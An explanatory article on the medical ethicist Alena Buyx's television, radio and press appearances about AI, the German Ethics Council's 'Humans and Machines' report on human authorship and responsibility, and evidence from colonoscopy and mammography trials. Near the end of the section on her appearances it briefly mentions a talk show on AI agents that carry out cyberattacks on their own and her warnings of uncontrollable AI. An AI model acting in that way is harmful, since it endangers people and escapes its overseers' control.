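# Alena Buyx on artificial intelligence in German television, radio and press

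## Who is Alena Buyx, and which German media appearances dealt with AI?

Alena Buyx is a German medical ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, where she is Professor of Ethics in Medicine and Health Technologies and directs the Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine. She has a doctorate in medicine and degrees in philosophy and sociology, according to the biography in Bayern Innovativ's *Prof. Dr. Alena Buyx*, and her research covers biomedical and public health ethics, solidarity and justice. She joined the German Ethics Council in 2016 and chaired it from 2020 to 2024, appearing often on television during the coronavirus pandemic. Gebhart (2024), in *Medical ethicist Alena Buyx*, introduced her as someone many people know from the talk shows and press conferences of those years. When she began to explain AI to general audiences, much of the public already knew her for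 explaining hard ethical questions on evening television.

### The Ethics Council and its report on AI

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent expert body that advises Germany's parliament, government and public on ethical questions. It holds hearings and publishes non-binding opinions. Members can serve at most two four-year terms, so Buyx's membership ended in 2024, along with her time as chair.

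The report on AI goes back to October 2020, when Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, asked the council to take up the subject. Buyx mentioned this request when she presented the report in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* (2023). She also mentioned two earlier opinions that the council had built on, one from 2017 on big data and health and one from 2019 on robotics in care. She had opened a public hearing of experts on 25 February 2021, and the council later published the transcript as *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2021).

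The council released its report, Humans and Machines (Mensch und Maschine), on 20 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an editorial for the council's newsletter, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2023), Buyx wrote that it had long been clear that AI would matter, but that she had not expected ChatGPT to enter everyday life with such force. She added that generative AI, the technology behind the chatbot, was only one of many forms of AI the council had considered in more than two years of work.

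It examines four fields. The medical examples include systems that help diagnose breast and prostate cancer, and chat-based psychotherapy. The school examples include tutoring programs and the use of cameras to monitor pupils' attention. The chapter on public communication covers the algorithms that select and delete social media posts, and the chapter on public administration covers software that supports decisions in welfare offices and police work. It then discusses ten themes that span the fields, including privacy, bias and the loss of human skills. Buyx said it was 300 pages long; there is also a short version, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023). Its common standard is that AI should extend, not diminish, human authorship, meaning people's capacity to act for their own reasons and answer for what they do.

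The report came from a working group rather than from Buyx alone. Judith Simon, a philosopher of information technology, was the group's spokesperson, and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin was her deputy there as well as deputy chair of the council. At the press conference, Buyx gave the introduction and covered medicine, Nida-Rümelin covered the philosophical groundwork, schools and public communication, and Simon covered public administration and the cross-cutting themes. Quotes from that day about schools or welfare offices are therefore likely to be from one of Buyx's colleagues. The council was divided over software that reads pupils' attention and emotions. Some members wanted it banned in schools, while others would not rule it out for the future if it demonstrably improved learning and left privacy and autonomy acceptably intact. Buyx could not easily take a side on this because,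 as chair, she spoke for the whole council.

### Appearances as chair

Buyx began appearing on television to discuss AI soon after the report, prompted by outside events. *Discussion about Artificial Intelligence*, published by her own Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine, lists two programmes: "Frühstart", an interview format of the private news channel n-tv, and "Berlin direkt", the political magazine of the public broadcaster ZDF. It gives no date, but names the occasion as a recent warning from developers and scientists including "the CEO of ChatGPT", who must be Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman signed the statement of 30 May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but not the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in development. The two broadcasts therefore most likely date from around the start of June 2023. Buyx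 used them to call for regulation and red lines.

*Robots and artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Munich Institute of Robotics and Machine Intelligence (MIRMI), of which Buyx is a member, lists her among the guests on a discussion programme but gives no broadcaster or date. The other guests were Judith Gerlach, Bavaria's minister for digital affairs; Ranga Yogeshwar, a physicist, author and television presenter; and Dagmar Schuller, an AI entrepreneur and vice president of the Munich chamber of commerce. Pepper, a humanoid robot that used ChatGPT to converse, also took part. Since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and Gerlach moved to the health ministry in November 2023, the programme falls between those dates. The broadcaster may be Bavarian, given the heavily Bavarian line-up, but this is a guess.

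On the radio, Buyx was a guest on "Der Tag mit ...", a programme on the national public culture station Deutschlandfunk Kultur in which a guest comments on the day's news. According to *The day with*, a notice from the Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine, she and the host, Korbinian Frenzel, talked about a basic allowance for children, the use of AI in schools and responsibility for nutrition. This notice has no date either. The governing coalition argued over the child allowance through much of 2023, so the broadcast plausibly dates from that year, though early 2024 is also possible.

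The dates are firmer from November 2023, because the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), an AI research centre where Buyx is a principal investigator, posts dated notices of its members' media work and collects those about her on one page. The dates given here are those of the notices, and a broadcast may have gone out some days earlier. On 23 November 2023, MCML reported that Buyx had visited "Studio 3 – live aus Babelsberg", a television show of the regional public broadcaster RBB. *Our PI Alena Buyx on RBB* (2023) gives the subjects as medicine, the work of heading the Ethics Council, ChatGPT and deepfakes (synthetic images or recordings that pass for real ones).

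The longest conversation from this period is an episode of "Die Schule brennt" ("School is on fire"), a podcast that the teacher and author Bob Blume hosts for the regional broadcaster SWR. Buyx and Blume talked about AI in education for almost 48 minutes, according to MCML's *Alena Buyx on SWR* (2024), a notice of 20 January 2024. They discussed the risks as well as the opportunities for individual learning and fair access to education. The episode is also the last of the dated appearances during Buyx's time as chair.

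### After the chair, and from guest to host

Buyx remained in public office after her term as chair of the German Ethics Council ended in 2024. She joined the federal government's Expert Council on Health and Resilience that April and, in January 2025, the German Council of Science and Humanities, which advises the federal and state governments on research and universities. As chair of the Ethics Council, she could speak about AI on its behalf. Since then she has spoken for herself, even where a headline or caption still mentions her old office.

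The trade-fair company NürnbergMesse published Buyx's interview with Reinhold Gebhart on 23 October 2024, after she had spoken at the opening of ConSozial, a trade fair for the social professions in Nuremberg. The interview includes a question about how far AI should go in nursing, though it counts as press only in a loose sense because a trade-fair company published it. In January 2025 she was among the experts in "Mein Mann lebt als KI weiter" ("My husband lives on as an AI"), a documentary from ARD Wissen, the science label of the public broadcasting network ARD. According to MCML (2025), she discussed digital versions of dead people and AI partners.

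Buyx moved from guest to host in September 2025, when she began co-hosting "NANO Talk", a science discussion programme on 3sat, a channel run jointly by German, Austrian and Swiss public broadcasters. She alternates with the journalist Stephanie Rohde. The two succeeded Gert Scobel, for many years one of the best-known presenters of science and philosophy on German television (MCML, *Alena Buyx Joins 3sat’s NANO Talk as New Co-Host*, 2025). AI was among the first subjects. Buyx discussed the essence of artificial intelligence with Björn Ommer, a Munich computer scientist whose group developed the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion (MCML, *Björn Ommer Featured on ZDF NANO Talk*, 2025). Both are principal investigators at MCML.

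Buyx's views are harder to infer from programmes she hosts than from those where she is a guest, because guests are there to give their opinions. A host may put a worry to an expert because viewers share it, or play down her own view to draw out the expert's, so a question from Buyx to Ommer is weak evidence of what she thinks. Hosting has evidently become part of how she presents herself. Her Mastodon profile lists her work as a presenter for 3sat's "Nano" alongside her professorship and her former role as chair of the Ethics Council.

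She has also continued to appear as a guest, with her two most recent appearances in September and October 2026. On 16 September, the investor site FinanzNachrichten.de carried a news-agency item, *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) ("Buyx warns of uncontrollable AI risks"), about her concern over the global race in AI. On 20 October, she was a guest on the late-evening talk show "Markus Lanz". According to ZDF's *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026* (2026), the subjects were AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and the uses of robots. The other guests were the AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit, the business executive Christoph Schell, and the writer and digital-affairs commentator Sascha Lobo.

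### What survives of each appearance

The council's own documents are good sources, but the broadcasts are mostly known from a few lines of summary. These gaps matter because the television interviews of 2023 reached far more people than any newsletter. The table lists the appearances alongside the council documents from the same years.

| Date | Occasion | Buyx's role | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
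| 25 February 2021 | Council hearing on AI | Chair | Edited transcript and video |
| 20 March 2023 | Press conference on the report | Chair | Prepared text |
| Probably around June 2023 | n-tv "Frühstart", ZDF "Berlin direkt" | Chair | One paraphrase for both |
| Between November 2022 and November 2023 | Discussion with Gerlach, Yogeshwar, Schuller and Pepper | Chair | Guest list |
| Probably 2023 | Deutschlandfunk Kultur "Der Tag mit ..." | Probably chair | List of topics |
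| August 2023 | Newsletter editorial | Chair | Signed text |
| November 2023 | RBB "Studio 3" | Chair | Two short summaries |
| January 2024 | SWR "Die Schule brennt" | Chair | Podcast episode, short summary |
| October 2024 | Interview at ConSozial | Former chair | Full text |
| January 2025 | ARD Wissen documentary | Former chair | Short summary of Buyx's part |
| September 2025 | 3sat "NANO Talk" with Ommer | Host | Video |
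| 16 September 2026 | News item on the AI race | Former chair | Report in indirect speech |
| 20 October 2026 | ZDF "Markus Lanz" | Former chair | ZDF's programme page, press reports |

The press-conference text is the best source for Buyx's exact words from her time as chair, though she may have departed from it when speaking. The council marked it with the usual German formula that the spoken word prevails and issued a corrected version a week later, so the text records what she meant to say and had approved. The council's press release from the day of the press conference supports the core of the text, quoting her with the same two rules that AI must extend human flourishing and not diminish it, and that AI must not replace people (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023).

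The wording of the institute's account of Buyx's n-tv and ZDF appearances is less reliable. The account merges the two broadcasts without making clear which remarks come from which. The English version also appears to be a careless translation, since it calls Buyx "he" at one point. It conveys her position, but through a summary that was apparently then translated.

The RBB appearance shows how much such summaries can vary. The research centre has posted two versions of its notice under the same date. The older one mentions ChatGPT and deepfakes. The newer one, MCML's *Alena Buyx on RBB* (2023), omits both and lists the debate on medical triage, Buyx's hardest moments and the growing influence of AI on "our collective future". Both may be accurate, as a talk show covers a lot of ground, but they give readers different ideas of the evening, and neither quotes Buyx on AI.

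Even a direct quotation in a notice about an appearance may come from another source. The centre's notice on the SWR podcast quotes Buyx as saying "AI must not replace humans", but attributes the sentence to a statement by the Ethics Council. The wording also matches the press release from ten months before. A hurried reader would take it for a line from the conversation with Blume. Only the episode can establish what she told him about schools.

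For the period after 2024, the ConSozial interview is the best text to quote, although it covers AI only briefly. The "NANO Talk" episode went into the broadcaster's media library and onto YouTube, so Buyx's questions to Ommer can be checked against the video. The press coverage of "Markus Lanz" is much less informative. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* (2026) announced a dispute between a researcher, a digital expert and an unnamed female ethicist. In the headline of the tabloid Express's *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht* (2026), Lanz interrupts a female expert who is talking about "relatively catastrophic" scenarios of doom. Buyx was the only woman on ZDF's guest list, so the phrase is almost certainly hers, but the headline is too short to show whether she was endorsing those scenarios or describing someone else's.

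## What does Buyx mean by saying that AI should extend human authorship?

At the press conference on 20 March 2023, Buyx summarised the council's conclusion by saying that the use of AI must extend human flourishing, authorship and scope for action, not diminish them, and that AI must not replace the human being. The press release by Deutscher Ethikrat (2023), in which she calls these "basic rules" for ethical evaluation, mentions only flourishing of the three aims. That version is easier to repeat on television, but it omits authorship, the term on which most of the argument depends.

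### The terms

Flourishing (Entfaltung, literally "unfolding") is the broadest of the three goods and means a person's general development. Scope for action means the options open to someone, so a job seeker with a choice of two training courses has more of it than one with a single offer. *Humans and Machines* (2023), the English summary of the German Ethics Council's report, bases authorship on people's everyday experience of themselves and each other as the originators of what happens. The council builds autonomy on this experience, and defines it as the ability to guide one's actions by rules one has set oneself. It counts something as an action only if a person does it purposively, intentionally and under control. An author in this sense weighs reasons, acts on them and can answer for the result, which is why the council treats freedom and responsibility as two sides of authorship.

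AI can give people more options while reducing their authorship. A caseworker whose computer ranks every applicant has more information and can get through more files, but if the caseworker merely confirms the ranking, the decisions no longer come from the caseworker's own reasons.

The ban on replacement is only partial. Julian Nida-Rümelin said at the same press conference that AI tools can replace teachers in some areas, such as vocabulary practice and arithmetic, and Buyx spoke of degrees of replacement. Deutscher Ethikrat rules out the complete replacement of human actors in any activity that can achieve its aim only through an encounter between people. The council also sees a limit where better technical performance starts to replace moral competence.

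Buyx presented the rule slightly differently on television. The Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine reports that on n-tv and ZDF she named the replacement of humans as a red line, then turned immediately to changes in the labour market. Many viewers will have understood this as a point about jobs. The council's rule does not settle questions about jobs, since a firm could automate a whole warehouse without removing any encounter that the work requires.

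Before the report, Buyx had also given a different kind of reason in an interview with the medical trade fair MEDICA. She called it a misconception that algorithms would replace doctors, because each algorithm performs one well-defined task. Better machines could prove that prediction wrong, but the 2023 rule would still apply because it is a demand on the people who use them.

### From delegation to a judgement

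The council's argument for the principle runs in four steps:

1. People delegate tasks to machines, from a small part of a task up to the point where the machine does all of it.
2. Delegation changes what people can do. It opens some options and closes others, for instance by making people dependent on a system, and this can happen without anyone intending it.
3. These effects fall unevenly. As Judith Simon put it at the press conference, more scope for some people can go along with less for others.
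4. One therefore has to judge each use separately, by asking who gains and who loses.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two steps, but the third is open to challenge. The council does not accept the rival conclusion that a system should be adopted if its total gains exceed its total losses. Simon said that wider options for some must not come at the expense of others, especially disadvantaged groups. In her opening statement, Buyx asked above all about the people about whom others make decisions.

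The idea of authorship explains why these people get special attention. The Deutscher Ethikrat describes delegating as itself an exercise of authorship. A mathematician who hands a calculation to a computer is using their own freedom, and others have little reason to object. An official who hands an applicant's case to a computer also exercises authorship, but over the applicant's life.

### Software in the welfare office

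Social benefits illustrate the steps better than most examples. In an invented case, an unemployed woman applies to a job centre for a retraining course. A program compares her record with those of earlier applicants and estimates how likely she is to find work afterwards. The official sees the estimate before deciding.

The official may well benefit from this. Caseworkers often rely on intuition, and the council welcomes software that helps them put their assessments on a firmer basis, correct them and treat similar cases alike. Data can even reveal old prejudices in an office's decisions. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computed result more than a human judgement. An official with a heavy caseload will find it easier to follow the program's result than to justify departing from it, and the program then in practice begins to make decisions it is officially only meant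 to support.

More consistent treatment also benefits the applicant, particularly if the official would otherwise have held her age against her. But the estimate describes a group. Simon gave the example of a program that puts the probability that someone will commit a crime at 99 per cent. Even then, nobody can know whether that person is the exception. The problem is worse in the retraining case because the probabilities are less extreme. If a hundred applicants each have a 20 per cent chance of finding work, an office that refuses them all turns away about twenty who would have succeeded, and it cannot tell which twenty.

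The applicant may also lose the chance to work out with an official what help she needs. That conversation can give her a sense that her own efforts matter, and the council warns that without that sense, even material help may have little lasting effect. The council also cites Austria's AMAS system, which forecasts job seekers' chances of returning to work. Critics objected that it followed the goals of a restrictive fiscal policy, when a welfare system should start from individual need. More accurate forecasts would not address this objection, because it concerns the system's aims.

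The same software can therefore pass or fail the test, because a low estimate may lead the official to offer the applicant more support, which expands their options, or to refuse the application, which reduces them. The council wants applicants to have access to the reasons for a decision and a right to object. It also suggests examining a reversed duty to justify, under which officials would have to give reasons for following the program's recommendation instead of for departing from it. The proposal is clever because it removes the convenience that feeds automation bias. But it would also use up some of the time the software saves, and officials could end up pasting in stock reasons.

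### Is the principle too general?

One objection to "extend, not diminish" is that almost anybody can agree with it. A software vendor will say that the software gives officials more options, a critic will say that it leaves applicants with fewer, and both can appeal to authorship. The council's split over software that reads pupils' attention is good evidence for this objection, since members who shared the principle still disagreed about a ban.

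Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology and council member, argued in a statement republished by Euro Security that even the complete delegation of decisions to AI can and should serve human autonomy, as long as there is no discrimination and the human side of the individual case is not lost. The council, however, generally recommends using AI to support decisions rather than replace them. In another text on Euro Security, Grunwald also insisted that humans must have the last word. His two positions are compatible if people have the last word on which decisions to delegate. But it matters a great deal to the woman at the job centre whether "the last word" means that an official reads her file or that a ministry once approved the program.

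Buyx anticipated this objection. She said the rules sound simple but are "alles andere als trivial" (anything but trivial), because one has to look closely at the degree of replacement and at who is affected, how and how much. The council had done this for many examples. This is a fair defence, but it implies that the two sentences do not decide cases by themselves. Much depends on more specific rules, such as Simon's rule that requirements must rise the more deeply a system intrudes and the harder it is to avoid. Even with these rules, the council has no formula for weighing benefits against harms, and probably nobody does. For example, the rules don't determine how much faster an office would have to pay thousands of claimants to make up for one more wrongful refusal.

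Taken literally, Buyx's wording is also too strong. If AI *must* extend authorship, a harmless program that leaves everyone's options unchanged would fail to meet the requirement. Simon said, more sensibly, that extension *should in principle* be the aim of delegation.

The principle can still require more than a plain cost-benefit calculation would. If applicants have lost the chance to explain themselves, an office does not meet the test just by showing that its software lowers costs or is more accurate on average.

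### Who answers for the decision?

Nida-Rümelin, who spoke directly after Buyx, argued that people can neither delegate their responsibility to machines nor share it with them. According to the council's report, only someone who can act with a purpose and control their actions can bear moral responsibility. Machines have no purposes of their own, so responsibility stays with the humans behind them. The council analyses responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, for what, to whom, before which authority and under which norm. At the job centre, the program cannot be the one who is responsible, but the official, the head of the office, the ministry that bought the software and the manufacturer all could be.

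Buyx said that AI *must not* replace people, while her colleague Nida-Rümelin, quoted in the English press release of the German Ethics Council (2023), said that AI *cannot* substitute for human responsibility or judgement. If AI cannot do this, a prohibition seems unnecessary, but it probably still matters because people can act as if AI could. The Innsbruck philosopher Anne Siegetsleitner makes this point about medicine in *Die Bedeutung der Ethik in einer zunehmend technisierten Medizin* (2023), where she sees a serious danger in the mistaken belief that one can cede responsibility to AI.

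In interviews, Buyx repeats the practical half of Nida-Rümelin's view. She told Gebhart that AI "can only ever be an aid and a tool". Particle.news' *AI in Medicine Divides Experts over Digital Twin Ethics and Diagnostic Accountability*, an automated summary and so weak evidence of her wording, reports that she insists doctors keep ultimate responsibility for diagnoses made with AI. She told MEDICA that apps which take over clinical support from doctors should count as potential medical devices, which would bring them under stricter requirements. These remarks concern which people and institutions should answer for AI, and don't include the philosophical claim that nobody can share responsibility with a machine. The institute's summary of her n-tv and ZDF interviews describes AI as developing "to a certain extent, on its own", which fits poorly with calling it a tool.

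The best-known objection starts from that awkwardness. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines open a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control, but a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that its manufacturer could not predict and its operator cannot correct in time. Neither of them can then be held responsible, and Matthias agrees with Nida-Rümelin that the machine cannot be either. His objection is awkward for the council because it implies that nobody is responsible for such behaviour.

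One reply is to move the responsibility back to an earlier decision. The job centre may be unable to foresee a particular error, but it can foresee that a system nobody fully understands will make some. The council suggests this when it mentions negligence and says that judgements of responsibility must allow for action under uncertainty. In an interview with Müller-Waldeck (2020), Simon granted that neither programmers nor users can trace how a deep-learning system reached its result, but held that only the people or organisations behind it can take responsibility. She added that the context determines whether this means the manufacturer or the user.

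Another reply is to assign responsibility in advance. In *Responsibly trusting artificial intelligence in medical imaging diagnostics*, Brandt, Fritz and colleagues suggest that product liability could place more responsibility on developers. The council wants every technical procedure to end with identifiable people who have the authority to decide and are able and obliged to take responsibility.

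Ensuring that people are able to check a machine's work is difficult. A working group of the Berlin-Brandenburg academy of sciences, BBAW (2020), describes an automation paradox. People automate a process because they consider the machine superior, yet humans must step in when it fails, sometimes with hardly any of the skill they would need. An official who cannot check the estimate can still sign the letter. The applicant then has a named person to complain to, and liability rules may get her compensation, but it would be unfair to blame the official for an error they had no means of spotting. The replies narrow Matthias's responsibility gap a good deal where institutions make sure beforehand that officials can check the machine's work. Nida-Rümelin's thesis alone does not narrow it, because it only rules out holding the machine responsible. The council acknowledges that it is often difficult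 to determine who bears how much responsibility.

### The short "no"

Buyx closed her opening statement by asking whether there can be a strong, independent machine intelligence that equals human intelligence, and whether machines, including future ones, can act intentionally in the full sense. She said the short answer to both questions was no, and left the longer one to Nida-Rümelin.

The meaning of the first "no" depends on how "strong" is defined. The council defines narrow AI as simulating human abilities in one domain and broad AI as simulating them in several, a difference of degree. Strong AI would go beyond even a perfect simulation of human thinking by having mental states, insight and emotions. By this definition, a machine could beat people at every intellectual task and still not be strong, so nothing it achieved could prove Buyx wrong. Most listeners, however, would take "equals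 human intelligence" to be about performance. The council also made a claim about performance. It argued that thinking cannot be simulated because human reason depends on a body and on lived experience, and that this limits how far AI can develop.

Results from 2026 count against that claim. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checks such proofs line by line, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lacking a body did not prevent a machine from helping to settle a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more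 than 160 years, so the first "no" looks wrong as a forecast about abstract reasoning. The proof is much weaker evidence about the abilities that the council lists under practical reason, such as empathy or weighing conflicting values.

It also does not settle whether Claude intended to prove anything. The council rejects the inference that a machine thinks because it performs as well as a person. It traces this inference to behaviourism, the study of behaviour without regard to inner life, and functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. One of its arguments is John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The council concludes that the knowledge of Chinese lies with whoever wrote the rulebook. This conclusion suits a program written by hand, but it does not fit the Riemann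 proof, because nobody at Anthropic had the proof to put into the rulebook.

That weakens one argument against machine thought without establishing that machines have intentions. A functionalist would say that a system which sets itself intermediate goals and changes its plan after an error has intentions in the only useful sense. The council would answer that this still describes only behaviour. Nida-Rümelin began his remarks by quoting Wittgenstein's claim that no phenomenon one could observe would ever be the intention itself. If that is right, a machine's performance can neither refute nor support the second "no". The claim applies equally to a human being seen from outside, so the council needs its further argument about bodies and shared human life to treat humans and machines differently.

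The council was more careful in writing than Buyx, its chair, was in speech. The council called it "questionable" whether a practice guided by reasons, as human life is, could ever be conceivable for machines, and it limited some of its denials to the systems that exist so far.

The thesis about responsibility depends on the second "no", because the council grants that machines able to act purposively and under control could bear responsibility and would have to count as persons. But the test of extension and diminution doesn't depend on it, because the woman at the job centre loses her course whether or not the program intended anything. The "no" is also little comfort about the dangers Buyx raised in *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken*, since humans can lose control of a system that has no intentions.

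## How does Buyx apply the principle to doctors, carers and digital copies of the dead?

Buyx began the medical part of the press conference in March 2023 with research, where AI can search large databases to predict individual illnesses, the spread of a virus or the structure of complex molecules. For patient care, she named tools for diagnosis and treatment, citing breast and prostate cancer. The recommendations were mostly cautious. She wanted AI products to be checked for quality, patients to keep their privacy even when research uses a lot of their data, and doctors to keep their skills.

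She also said that AI applications that demonstrably outperform conventional treatment should reach every patient group they suit. But she said that replacing doctors completely with AI endangers patients' welfare, and that even the acute staff shortage in some parts of the health service does not justify it. These two demands can conflict, but a hospital can meet both as long as doctors working with AI get the best results. Since 2023, researchers have published a good deal of evidence on whether they do.

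### Do doctors lose skills when they work with AI?

When Buyx warned about deskilling, hardly anyone had measured it in medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, searched the literature up to November 2024 and found guidelines and reviews that warned of deskilling, but no original research on it in colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

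At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations without AI in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the patients were comparable, about one in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

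The two periods may not have been comparable. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free capacity from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. Busier doctors may find less for reasons unrelated to AI. The detection rate for examinations with AI in the second period was 25.3 per cent, also below the original 28.4. The gap could be chance, but if the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, one would expect the AI to make up for it.

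Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of examinations in the three phases. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, almost none of the gain remained in the third phase.

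Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival groups. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, because when the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days. That is plausible, but their trial cannot rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

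In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to the alarm more than to the finding. They argue that doctors practise less of what a tool reliably does for them and turn their attention elsewhere, for instance from watching every frame to exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots. In their view, it becomes unsafe only if hospitals lose the skills they need when the AI is missing or wrong. They therefore recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the system off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

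The calculator comparison works less well for trainees, who have no skill yet to preserve. In another of the letters, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors will look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found the opposite in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025). Doctors who had trained with AI got better results later on, but the study included only six people. In October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* still found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI, the Polish one. Buyx's warning was a sensible precaution, and practice without AI is an easy way to act on it, but nobody has yet shown that the loss of skill is lasting or general.

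### What the mammography trial found

The evidence for benefit under human supervision is much stronger. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to one method or the other.

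AI-supported screening had already detected 29 per cent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Screening also finds tumours that would never have caused trouble, so a better test of its benefit is the number of interval cancers, which women discover between two screening rounds after a normal result. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand women. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

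Lund University's headline of fewer missed cancers goes a little too far. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support was at most 20 per cent worse on interval cancers, and they succeeded. But the result is compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so the drop from 93 to 82 may be due to chance. There is also German evidence from PRAIM, a real-world study of 463,094 women. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives PRAIM's detection rates as 6.7 per thousand with AI support and 5.7 without, with about the same number of women called back for further tests. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, so it is weaker evidence than MASAI.

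All this supports Buyx's demand for access and shows how much replacement her principle allows. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, but the AI took over nearly half of the radiologists' reading in a speciality that is short of staff, and the women were at least no worse off.

### If the machine did better alone

A radiologist may not always be necessary. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI alone found 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists, a difference chance could easily explain. One radiologist with AI found 104 per cent as many as the two radiologists, slightly more than AI alone, so this trial does not show that doctors worsen the AI's results.

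The Spanish AITIC trial went further and let the AI clear low-risk mammograms by itself. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that no radiologist read about two-thirds of the examinations. The AI had thus already replaced the doctor at this step for most women in the AI group. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per thousand, according to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer, though 14.8 per cent more women had to come back for further tests.

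Buyx justifies the ban on completely replacing doctors by patients' welfare. The ban would defeat that purpose if a large trial showed that AI alone performed better than radiologists using AI, because the radiologists sometimes overruled correct warnings. A woman whose tumour the AI had flagged and the doctor had dismissed would gain nothing from the doctor's involvement. The ban would also conflict with Buyx's demand that superior tools reach all suitable patients. The staff shortage makes this worse, because for some patients the alternative to AI is a long wait. People could still supervise the system by checking samples of its work and tracking interval cancers.

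The best reply is that a trial measures one system on one population over a few years, while scanners, software and patients keep changing. Somebody has to notice when the results get worse, and if radiologists stop reading images, nobody will be able to do so after a generation. A single system that reads a whole country's mammograms also repeats the same mistake in every clinic, whereas two radiologists tend to make different ones. Patients also need more than a correct reading. Whether a frail woman of 85 should have an operation depends on what she wants from the years she has left, and she needs someone who can talk this through with her and take responsibility for the advice.

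This is a good argument for keeping doctors, but a weaker one for involving a doctor at every step. The council's rule protects activities that depend on an encounter between people, and a woman at a screening appointment usually doesn't meet the radiologists who read her images. If AI alone missed fewer cancers without raising many more false alarms, and hospitals kept enough radiologists in practice to check the system, insisting on a human reader would harm patients. Buyx's ban still makes sense for the conversation about treatment, which does depend on such an encounter.

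### Care, psychotherapy and chatbots

Buyx applies much the same principle to nursing. When Gebhart asked her in October 2024 what AI should be allowed to do in care, she said that it could at least partly take over recurring administrative tasks. She thought people should give it what is "tiring, annoying and also a little repetitive" but keep it out of the core of nursing. Where there is a human relationship between patient and carer, she said, "it should remain human".

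The principle works well for paperwork but less well for bedside care. Helping someone eat is tiring and repetitive, but it may also be the longest time anybody spends with that person all day. It fits Buyx's description of tasks suited to machines, but under her rule about relationships it should stay with the carer. Since her own examples are administrative, she would presumably want the carer to keep doing it.

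The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) similarly says in *Von ärztlicher Kunst mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) that AI can relieve doctors of repetitive tasks and so create more room for contact with patients. It can, but employers could equally use the saved hours to cut posts. Buyx told Gebhart that an ageing population and the shortage of skilled workers call for solutions that use the full potential of new technology. Whether patients get more human attention depends on staffing decisions, which the interview does not cover.

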